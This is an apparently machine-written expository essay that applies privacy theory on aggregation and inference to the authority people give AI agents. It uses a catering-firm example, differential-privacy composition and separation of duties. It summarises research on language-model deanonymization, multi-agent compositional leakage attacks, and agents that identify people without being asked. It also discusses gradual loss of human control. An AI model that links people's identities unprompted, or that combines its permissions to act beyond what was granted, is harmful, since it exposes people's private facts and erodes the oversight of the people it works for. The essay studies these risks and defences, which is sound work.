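# Aggregation and Inference Harms in Privacy Theory as a Model for Accumulated AI Authority

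## Small disclosures of data and small grants of authority

In privacy theory, aggregation means combining separate pieces of data about a person, and inference means deriving a fact the person never disclosed, such as an illness, from facts they did disclose. The two ideas explain how a collection of data can do harm even when each piece looks harmless. The American law professor Daniel Solove made aggregation its own category of privacy problem. People now hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems one small permission at a time, and some researchers fear that these permissions add up to a degree of control that nobody chose to give. The privacy arguments may also explain this pattern, depending on whether what each assumes about data is also true of authority.

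Writers on privacy use the word "harm" fairly strictly. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) defines harms as injuries, setbacks, losses and impairments to well-being that leave a person or a society worse off, and sorts privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. A "problem" is broader and covers any undesirable state of affairs, even one that may not have set anyone back yet. A badly guarded file on someone is a problem, but courts disagree about whether the risk it creates is already a harm.

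The vocabulary of authority comes from the law of agency, in which an agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation called the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains agency as a capacity to create legal relations between the principal and outsiders. When the agent orders flour, for example, the principal owes the money. The principal may give this authority expressly or by implication. Authority can also be ostensible, when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has it.

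An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making payments, as well as answering questions. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that such systems pursue goals on their user's behalf with limited human supervision. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a person who delegates work (the principal) assigns responsibility and authority as well as splitting the job into tasks. This section concerns decision authority, the right to settle a matter without asking the principal again. A grant is a single act by which a principal gives an AI system limited decision authority. Accumulated authority is everything that the system, or several systems together, can settle under all the grants combined.

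### A business owner and seven grants

Take the owner of a small catering firm who gives one AI agent seven grants over about two years, each some months after the last:

1. sort the incoming mail;
2. keep the calendar;
3. answer suppliers;
4. pay invoices under $500;
5. add new suppliers to the approved list;
6. rank job applicants;
7. write the monthly report that the owner reads.

The firm is imaginary and the tasks are ordinary clerk's work. Each grant looks minor for a different reason: the owner can still open any letter and move any appointment, the payments have a ceiling, a ranking is not a hiring decision, and a report is not a decision of any kind. Yet every task includes some authority to decide. For example, whoever sorts the mail decides which letters the owner sees first.

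A careful owner might screen the grants by asking which actions they could undo. Tomašev and colleagues recommend something similar, with tighter controls on irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or sending an external email, than on drafting a message. By that standard, the replies to suppliers and the payments should get close scrutiny, and the monthly report almost none. But because the owner checks each grant separately, this screen can't show what two of them do together.

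Small grants of authority do accumulate, at least among programmers. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Most of these rules are broader than they look, since 43% of users had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice comes close to allowing any command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

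The 3% is hard to interpret, because nearly all the requests may have been sensible or people may have stopped reading them. But the 39% suggests that users push back more when they see a whole course of action at once.

The catering firm's owner could be worse off by having less control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Owners who give up the calendar but keep that ability have lost nothing important. But they may have lost some of it if they set next year's goals from a report that the agent wrote about suppliers it chose. The paper describes how an organisation that adopts AI-recommended goals can drift from its real priorities "without any single decision being clearly wrong".

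Most of the worry about accumulated authority concerns societies rather than single firms. Chin and colleagues write that humanity can lose control through a "gradual, compounding accumulation of local (and often rational) delegations", which other researchers call gradual disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar build-up, in which reasonable handovers together weaken people's means of challenging and revising decisions. They caution that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, since people may keep the power to replace the system or change the arrangement.

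### How a total can be worse than its parts

A cumulative harm is the sum of small harms, each visible to anyone who examines the step that caused it. Citron and Solove give the example of unwanted email, where one message is a minor inconvenience but hundreds are a serious imposition. For authority, suppose the catering firm's agent pays invoices without comparing them with deliveries, and suppliers overcharge by $15 on each of forty invoices a month. The firm loses $600 a month. Anyone who compares one invoice with its delivery note will find the $15 overcharge, and adding that check to the agent's work would prevent the whole loss.

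Citron and Solove call their email case an "aggregation of small harms", which is easy to confuse with Solove's other sense of aggregation, combining data. They conflate the two in their footnote to the passage, where they support a claim about adding up small harms with Solove's remark that "little bits of innocuous data can say a lot in combination". Innocuous data are not small harms, so an explanation that works for spam may not work for them.

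KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, draw the line that the footnote blurs. A harm is compositional, in their account, when it appears only in the combination and a reviewer of any single step would rightly find nothing wrong. They set three conditions:

- each step obeys the rules that apply to it;
- each step is necessary to the result;
- the chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where someone shared it, against the norms of that setting or a legal rule that protects the information, with a real effect on that person.

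Their main example is a cancer survivor who has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, with its memory feature on, about the fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft answers don't mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, reads the form and rates the applicant as a higher risk. The premium would not have risen without all of these steps. Each has a lawful basis, but together they defeat the legal protection.

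The catering firm can be harmed in a similar way. A company that nobody at the firm has heard of applies by email to become a supplier. The agent checks the application against the owner's rules, finds it complete, and adds the company to the list of approved suppliers. Two weeks later the company bills the firm $480 for "directory services". The agent pays because the supplier is approved and the amount is under $500. When the owner made the payment grant, only suppliers the owner had chosen could receive money. The later grant, which let the agent add suppliers, removed that safeguard without changing the $500 limit, and someone reviewing either grant by itself would miss the problem.

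Two points in KC and colleagues' definition need care when it is applied to authority. The first is that a step is right or wrong only relative to some set of rules. They consider the objection that the chatbot already broke European data-protection law when it reused the health conversation, since that law ties the use of data to a stated purpose. They reply that the stated purpose was "personalised assistance" and the reuse fell within it. A narrower purpose would have made the step itself unlawful. Similarly, an owner could adopt a rule that no system may both add suppliers and pay them. The fifth grant would then clearly break the rule, and an ordinary review would catch it. So whether a harm counts as compositional depends partly on how good the rules for single steps are.

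The conditions also require a real effect. An agent that could add a company and pay it, but never has, meets at most the first two conditions. In Citron and Solove's terms, the unused power is a problem, but whether it is a harm is open to dispute.

*Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (Kahn, 2023) uses the term "threshold cases" for those in which many actions feed one variable and harm begins only when that variable passes a certain level. The usual example is car exhaust, which Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* uses in summarising the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of accumulative harm. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but many cars together make the air unhealthy. With data, a retailer's model might predict nothing useful about a shopper from five purchases but a good deal from fifty. With authority, the threshold might be the point at which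 the owner can no longer run the firm by hand during a week when the agent is out of service. Each grant leaves the owner with a little less practice, until one no larger than the others passes that threshold.

There may be no such exact number. Kahn has a separate category for outcomes, such as gentrification, that worsen only with large changes and where no single contribution makes a morally significant difference. An owner's control of a business may well weaken in that way.

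The supplier fraud needs two different things, unlike threshold cases, which need only more of the same thing. Kahn calls harms of the first sort "compound" and gives the example of a lake. Twenty people release one harmless chemical into it, thirty release another and forty a third. The three chemicals react in any amount, and the resulting gas kills six people. The gas would still form if any one of the ninety releases were removed, so no single release is necessary, and KC and colleagues' second condition, read strictly, would exclude the case. It makes more sense to ask whether each *kind* of step is necessary. The same reading suits authority. If the catering firm's agent can also charge a company card, it can still pay after the invoice grant is withdrawn.

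Ninety people acted at the lake without coordinating, whereas the catering firm's owner made all seven grants and could list them on one sheet of paper. For KC and colleagues, the hard privacy cases are those in which no single company ever has all the pieces at once. A lone owner with one agent is an easier case, but thousands of owners who each make a few grants to systems from the same developer are much closer to the lake.

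### When an argument about data carries over to authority

Hardly anyone has compared accumulated data with accumulated authority directly. Two 2026 papers on the security of AI agents come near it, but both are mainly about knowledge. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) formally poses the problem of whether, given authorised access to resources d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ, the result r of synthesising them with a function f is authorised for the principal who requested it. The paper does not pose the equivalent question about authority, which is whether an owner who made several grants ever authorised the outcome that they jointly make possible. It cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks which together violate security policy, with a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios. That attack seems to be at least as much about action as about knowledge,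 yet the paper presents it as evidence of the inference problem.

The other paper, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), compares agents with statistical databases, where a series of safe-looking queries can leak a protected fact. It finds that the analogy holds in principle, because permitted accesses can combine into knowledge that nobody permitted. But defences such as auditing queries or adding noise do not transfer directly, because database theory assumes a fixed dataset and statistical queries, while an agent combines changing outputs from many tools by reasoning in ordinary language.

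*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that each permission may look innocuous while the whole configuration creates a risk that a permission-by-permission review misses. The argument comes from access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what, and draws little on privacy theory. Parisel shows that grants of authority can create risks in combination, but this leaves open whether privacy scholars' reasons for worrying about data also apply to those grants.

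A better test than resemblance is whether the premise that makes the total worse than the parts in a privacy argument is also true of authority. In the insurance case, the premise is that something brings the pieces together. The chatbot's memory carried a private conversation into a form, and KC and colleagues note that the health hints would not have appeared if the chatbot could draw only on notes from similar situations. For the catering firm, the premise holds if payments follow automatically from a list the agent controls, but not if the owner confirms each new supplier in person. The privacy argument therefore applies to the firm only under the first arrangement, which the owner can inspect and change.

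Hundreds of unwanted emails are worse than one because each takes some of the recipient's limited attention. A grant of authority, by contrast, takes the owner a moment's thought once and then saves time every week. An owner who has made seven grants mostly notices the free time, and so is less likely to see that something is wrong than someone with three hundred unwanted emails.

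## How harmless pieces of data combine into new knowledge

Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, sorts privacy problems into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it, and invading people's lives and choices. Aggregation belongs to processing, along with identification (tying data to a particular person) and secondary use (using data for a purpose the person never agreed to). Processing needs no new data, so a shopper who willingly handed over every record in a file can still lose some privacy when a company combines them.

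Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a summary of Solove's article, quotes his claim that combining data creates "synergies", so that the pieces together reveal facts that no piece reveals alone. Solove adds that people didn't expect anyone to learn those facts when they gave up each piece. New knowledge and surprise can each occur without the other. The summary's example of useful aggregation is Amazon, which combines a customer's recent purchases to suggest other products. This produces new knowledge, but it probably surprises few customers now. A patient whose clinic sends a single letter to an employer is unpleasantly surprised, although no data was combined.

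Solove writes only about data, but his claim about expectations also applies fairly well to authority. The catering firm's owner expected payments under $500 to go to suppliers the owner had chosen, and a later grant of authority defeated that expectation. Solove's claim about synergies is harder to apply to authority because it depends on how the pieces combine.

### A criminal record made of public entries

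The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem well before Solove named it, in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for the criminal records, or "rap sheets", of four members of the Medico family. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people. A state crime commission had described the Medicos' company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the files after their subjects died, but refused to release that of Charles Medico, who was still alive. The Reporters Committee dates the lawsuit to 1979.

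The requesters argued that Medico could have almost no privacy interest in a list of his arrests and convictions, because these are public events, usually on file at a courthouse. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records that a diligent searcher might find in courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It added that if the entries were freely available, nobody would need to ask the FBI for them. Forty-seven states restricted summaries of a person's criminal history even though the individual events were public. Congress had also limited who could receive rap sheets, which the Court took as recognition that the power of a compilation "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". It ruled that the FBI could withhold the rap sheets of private citizens as a class, without weighing each request.

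Lawyers call the interest that the Court protected "practical obscurity", the privacy people have because facts about them are hard to find. Practical obscurity is only part of what Solove means by aggregation. A rap sheet reveals nothing that the courthouse files don't contain, but it makes the information easier to find. *Access and Aggregation* (Solove, 2002) describes privacy as an expected limit on how accessible information is, which fits the case better. The ruling is also narrow, because the Court was interpreting one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and noted that constitutional protection is a separate question.

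An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, objects to calling this kind of harm a loss of privacy, because much of the data comes from events in public, such as driving through a toll booth, and people give it away without much thought. But the essay accepts that such data can become sensitive in aggregation, so it mostly disputes the word. Solove's *Understanding Privacy* offers an answer by treating privacy as a family of different things with no single essence. On that view, a harm can belong to the family even if nobody disclosed a secret.

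### Two bits that reveal nothing apart

Information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver learns from a message, offers a much purer example than the rap sheet. Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, take the same medical test, and each is equally likely to test positive or negative whatever the other's result. Let A be 1 if Ana tests positive and 0 if she tests negative. Let B be 1 if the two results differ and 0 if they match. The secret, S, is Ben's result, coded the same way as Ana's. Then S = A XOR B, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

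| A: Ana's result | B: do the results differ? | S: Ben's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. A stranger who learns only that Ana tested positive can rule out the top two rows, but Ben is negative in one of the remaining rows and positive in the other. A stranger who learns only that the results differ is left with the second and fourth rows and the same even odds. Writing I for the information that one thing carries about another:

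I(S; A) = 0 bits, I(S; B) = 0 bits, I(S; A and B together) = 1 bit.

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, so A and B together reveal Ben's result completely. A reviewer who examined them separately would correctly find no leak in either, so reviewing single items more carefully can't solve the problem. KC and colleagues call this structure compositional.

In real data, each piece usually reveals only a little about who someone is, but together the pieces narrow down who it could be. Picking one person out of the 248 million in the United States in 1990 takes just under 28 bits of information. A person's sex supplies about one bit. A full date of birth supplies up to 15, since an 80-year span has about 29,000 dates, and a five-digit postcode supplies up to 15 more, with roughly 30,000 in use. The total of up to 31 bits is more than enough. There are about 1.7 billion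 possible combinations, or seven for every person, so most people have a combination that no one else shares.

This narrowing happens because the bits add up, without any synergy. But the harm comes suddenly, when only one candidate is left and everything else in the record is tied to a name.

### Postcodes, film ratings and phone masts

In a now-famous calculation from 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used 1990 census figures to estimate that postcode, sex and date of birth single out 87% of Americans. Sweeney had already used these details to find the hospital records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. The state had released its employees' hospital records without names, and Sweeney matched them with a $20 copy of the voter list for Cambridge. Six voters shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of those lived in his postcode.

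In 2006 Philippe Golle repeated the estimate with the 2000 census and got 63%. People who quote the 87% often leave out this large correction. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026), for example, opens with the older figure. Still, 63% of the population is enough to support Sweeney's point that removing names doesn't make a record anonymous.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov extended the idea in 2008 to data that does not seem identifying. Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with the names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The researchers assumed that an attacker knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films and accepted the best match only if it scored much higher than the next best. Eight ratings, two of which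 could be wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. They then compared the data with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two apparent matches.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of location data on 1.5 million mobile phone users, recorded hourly and only as precisely as the nearest phone mast. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Blurring the data helped little. Uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

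These percentages measure how many people are unique in a dataset. To identify someone by name, an attacker also needs a second source that contains the name. For many years, the effort of finding that source and writing a program to match the two gave most people a good deal of practical obscurity.

### Language models that link accounts

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models, the technology behind chatbots, remove much of that effort. Their method starts with ordinary posts instead of the table of ratings that the Netflix attack needed. One model reads a person's posts and extracts clues such as jobs, cities and interests. A search then finds the most similar candidates, and another model compares them and either picks one or makes no match. A confidence score determines which matches the system reports.

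In one test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names and links from the forum accounts and had the system look for each person among about 89,000 forum users. When they tuned the system so that 99% of its reported matches were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

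Another of their tests comes closer to measuring aggregation. The researchers split the posts of Reddit users who discuss films into two profiles per person and tried to rejoin them. With 90% of reported matches correct, they rejoined the profiles of 3.1% of users whose two profiles had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more in common. People who share more films may differ in other ways, such as writing longer posts. But the trend is what we would expect from the narrowing argument, and no single film in the profiles is a secret.

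In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reran the Netflix attack with AI agents. They gave the agents a pool of 1,000 anonymous rating histories and a few ratings from one of them, with the dates and scores slightly altered. Given only two ratings, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method with its standard settings. The agent worked from plain instructions, so nobody had to design a matching formula for it. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the original method, at 53.3%, and its results varied widely between runs. With four or more ratings, both models and the original method succeeded more than 90% of the time.

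They also found that agents link people when nobody asks them to. In one set of tests, an agent received two small tables with exactly one person in common and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. An instruction to respect privacy cut Claude's average from 77% to 7%, while its success rate on the business task fell from 97% to 92%. The unprompted cases are perhaps the most troubling for privacy theory, because the user had no bad purpose that a rule could forbid.

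Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested newer models on a harder task, naming the author of a single text with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorized them. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Other models did much worse on the peer reviews, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.4%, according to the Chinese journalist 一水 (2026) in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*.

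The attacker supplies only one text, but Iyyer found that accuracy depends on how much of the author's writing the model was trained on. The aggregation happened during that training, years after most of the authors wrote and before anyone asked about them. Someone who posts a short anonymous comment today is adding to a collection that already exists, and can't really judge the comment's risk by rereading it.

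### Answers that leak only together

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes two ways an outsider can learn an undisclosed fact. The outsider may deduce it from a single response, which the survey calls inference, or only by combining two or more responses, which it calls composition. Guessing hidden traits from a profile can involve either. Composition is closer to the XOR example, and researchers now include it in tests with several agents.

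Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, imagine a company whose agents each hold one table. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has the purchases for each customer number, and a third has insurance claims. Each answers questions about its own table. An attacker who questions all three learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer from this combination, which no single agent holds, that he may be worried about his heart.

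The researchers ran 119 scenarios of this kind. When the defending agents only reasoned step by step about their own data, the attacker failed completely in 31.1% of the sensitive cases if the agents ran the open model Qwen3-32B, and in 70.5% if they ran GPT-5. When the agents could pool their records of what the attacker had asked and each had a veto, those figures rose to 86.5% and 88.0%.

The agents seem to have improved only partly because they could see the total. A Qwen agent that voted several times with itself, without seeing the others' records, stopped 97.1% of attacks, more than the agents that pooled their records. But it let only 57.4% of harmless requests succeed, compared with 70.2% for the agents that pooled. So a good deal of the protection came from refusing more often, and seeing the total seems to have helped mainly in telling harmful combinations from useful ones. Patil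 and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in every scenario, so their leak rates are closer to an upper limit than to what an average attacker would achieve.

### How serious the risk is for ordinary people

Critics have long argued that researchers exaggerate the danger of identification. In 2012, for example, Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out that the Cambridge voter list used to identify Weld covered only a little over half of the city's residents. A man who wasn't registered to vote could have shared Weld's birth date and postcode, so the match alone didn't prove that the identification was correct. Sweeney could be confident partly because newspapers had reported Weld's hospital visit.

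The newer experiments have similar weaknesses. Lermen and colleagues say their results may overestimate real-world success, since people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page weren't trying to hide. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations with the names masked, it identified one person, who belonged to a group of at most twelve possible users. Protection can also work well where professionals apply it. Maier (2026) reports in *The Text Beside the Image* that replacing the identifying details in hospital documents "has become very safe" when enough detection programs look for them.

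In a partial reply, Lermen and colleagues say that an attack may well find a smaller share of people outside the laboratory, but they see no reason why its reported matches should be wrong more often. Even a low success rate matters when one attempt costs between $1 and $4 and an attacker can try thousands of accounts. A hospital or a website also can't take back data it has published, so a release has to be safe against later models as well as today's. The critics seem to be right about most people and about the early percentages, but the 2026 results make their position on people who write a lot online hard to defend.

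A separate objection is that aggregation does a great deal of good. Medical research and official statistics depend on combining records, and Patil and colleagues included harmless combinations in their tests because companies need them, for instance to spot duplicate insurance claims. A ban on combining data would lose these benefits. Hospitals and census offices need a way to publish useful totals while limiting what anyone can learn about one person, and that requires a way to add up small leaks.

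### The mathematics of adding up

Totals can easily reveal facts about individuals. If a firm reports that 41 of its staff have diabetes, and then that 40 of its staff other than Maria do, anyone can work out that Maria has diabetes. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 that adding small errors to every answer gives little protection if there are many questions.

A database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as 1 for an illness and 0 for none. An attacker may name any group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and every answer is within E of the truth. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then writes down any imaginary database whose counts are all within E of the answers. For the group of people who have a 0 in the real database and a 1 in the imaginary one, the real count is zero and the imaginary count is the size of the group. The answer is within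 E of both counts, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to people with a real 1 and an imaginary 0, so the imaginary database is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker learns the correct bit for at least 960 of them.

Nobody could ask about every group that can be formed from 1,000 people, because there are 2 to the power of 1,000 of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that a manageable number of random questions can recover almost the whole database, even if no single answer is revealing. For a database of *n* people, on the order of *n* times the square of its logarithm questions are enough if the errors in the answers are well below the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 for a million people.

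Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns this result into a budget. A method M of publishing statistics, which adds random noise, is ε-differentially private if the following holds for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set O of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O]

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) measures how much the result can leak about that person. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. An observer who thought there was a 1% chance that Maria has diabetes could raise that estimate to at most about 1.1% after seeing the result.

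When several releases use the same data, their factors of e^ε multiply, so the exponents add. Under this rule, called basic composition, *k* releases that are each ε-differentially private are together *k*ε-differentially private. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, the total is 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. One hundred answers that are nearly harmless individually could therefore move the observer's estimate about Maria from 1% to over 99% without violating the guarantee.

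Basic composition assumes that every answer leaks as much as possible in the same direction. In fact the noise makes some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so the leaks partly cancel. Advanced composition, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, takes account of this. It allows a small probability δ′ that the leak exceeds the stated total, and in return gives

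ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, with δ′ = 0.00001, the terms are:

- 0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) ≈ 4.80
- 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 1.05

The total is about 5.85, or 5.9 after rounding. The observer's estimate about Maria can now rise from 1% to no more than about 78%, except with a probability of at most one in 100,000. That is much better than 99%, but still high. With these settings, the basic rule gives the lower total for up to 28 queries. Both totals are upper limits, and the real leak may be far smaller.

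The theorems work because three conditions hold:

- Each release has a worst-case measure, which limits the leak whatever the attacker already knows.
- There is a rule for adding the measures.
- Someone sees every release and keeps the count. If two hospitals each publish statistics at ε = 1 about the same patients, the patients' basic total is 2, but neither hospital's books show it.

The worst-case condition deals with the XOR problem. A and B each leak nothing when measured in isolation, so adding their leakages gives zero, even though together they reveal Ben's result. Differential privacy requires the limit on B to hold even for someone who has already seen A. B would fail this test because it completely reveals Ben's result to that person.

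Researchers are trying to extend this kind of accounting to AI agents. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines the total leakage for a chain of agents in which each agent holds its own secrets and passes on only its output. Traces of an early secret can survive in later outputs even though no agent sends the secret itself. Patil and colleagues caution that, as with the hospitals, privacy guarantees for each model separately don't cover what several models reveal together.

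None of this work measures authority, but we can apply the conditions to the catering firm. Payments meet them fairly well. The $500 limit caps the loss on any one invoice, losses in dollars can be added together, and the owner can read every payment on a bank statement. Ten payments can't cost more than $5,000, and the owner could set a monthly ceiling just as a census office sets a total ε. The other grants of authority are harder to measure. The power to decide which letters the owner reads first has no obvious unit, and there is no obvious rule for adding it to the power to write the monthly report. The worst case for one grant also depends on the others, as the fraudulent supplier's $480 bill showed.

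## How minor permissions combine into power that none gives alone

At the catering firm, the right to add suppliers and the right to pay small invoices together let the agent pay anyone in small amounts. Neither right allows this alone, so the pair comes close to the XOR example. The agent also writes the monthly report, which gives it no further access to money. But the owner would expect to learn about a strange supplier from that report, so the agent has a good deal of control over whether the owner notices one.

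### Old rules for keeping powers apart

Bookkeepers have long guarded against such combinations through separation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may hold certain pairs of powers. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney made the rule central to commercial computer security in April 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier work had favoured confidentiality, which the military needed, at the expense of integrity, the accuracy of records. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text, adds that a business can check its records against the physical world, for example by counting stock.

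Clark and Wilson's example is a purchase in four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. If a different person does each step, an improper purchase should be detected unless they conspire. Someone who does all four can order goods from a company that doesn't exist and pay for them, which is almost the same as the catering fraud.

Under the strict version of the rule, a clerk who prepares payment vouchers may never issue cheques. Under the looser version, the clerk may do both jobs but may not issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The looser version would suit the catering firm. The agent could go on adding suppliers and paying invoices, and the owner would confirm only payments to suppliers the agent had added. That would have stopped the $480 bill with little extra work for the owner.

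Least privilege, a better-known principle, would not have stopped the fraud. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), saying that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. But the agent's job includes both adding suppliers and paying them, so neither permission is excessive. Parisel makes the same criticism of least privilege for AI agents, whose permissions can also combine with those of other agents. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended "separation of privilege", reasoning that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, and this principle is relevant to the fraud.

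David Brewer and Michael Nash applied the idea to information in 1989, in a policy they called the Chinese wall. The policy groups competing companies into classes. A consultant may choose any company in a class, but after opening that company's files may not open those of the others. *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a University of Texas lecture, gives the example of a consultant to one airline, who might breach confidentiality by also advising United Airlines but could advise McDonald's without a conflict. So whether someone may read a file depends on what that person has read before, and two people with the same job can have different rights to the same file.

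Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy is probably the closest the older literature comes to connecting aggregated data with accumulated authority, since it restricts which permissions a person can combine to prevent a dangerous combination of knowledge. Brewer and Nash also saw that information could leak through a third party. Suppose one consultant advises Bank A and an oil company, and another advises Bank B and the same oil company. Both obey the rule against advising competitors, but if the first copies Bank A's figures into the oil company's file, Bank B's consultant can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore restricted writing as well as reading. AI agents that share a folder can leak information in the same way.

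### Counting the combinations

With *n* grants there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Grants | Pairs | Groups of three | Hours to review both, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 22 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 347 |

An owner who reviews 20 grants one at a time leaves 1,330 pairs and groups of three unchecked. A twenty-first grant, however small, adds 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Larger groups can matter too, and 20 grants form more than a million of those.

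These counts overstate the danger, because nearly all the combinations are harmless. Letting the same agent keep the calendar and rank job applicants, for example, adds little risk. But reviewing permissions one at a time can't show which few pairs are dangerous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* has a checklist item on whether any two permitted tools would together disclose more than a task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. It finds that most current deployments cannot pass this check. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* says that any adequate system must be able to define which combinations of resources are permitted.

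*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people miss a bad combination of actions. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

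Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55.0% of the bad requests. When they could also see the exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a display that linked the relevant steps and showed their combined result, they approved 24.2%. The adjusted improvement over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

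So most of the benefit came from giving people more information, and a smaller part from arranging it better. Showing the exact action, without the instruction or the log, already cut bad approvals to 43.3%. A third of the bad requests could be recognized from the request alone, so the 55.0% doesn't measure only missed combinations. For violations that depended on several steps, where people most need help, the linked display seems to have been no better than the log, since people approved 7 of 30 with either one.

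### Forbidden combinations for AI agents

The alternative is to have software check the combinations. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes "composition closure", a list of combinations of actions that an agent may not complete within one session, meaning one continuous task. An agent's scope has four parts, S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources it may use;
- A is the set of action types it may perform, such as "read" or "send externally";
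- D is the set of data classes it may handle;
- X is the set of forbidden pairs of action types.

When an agent with scope S₁ passes work to a sub-agent whose role has scope S₂, the sub-agent receives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

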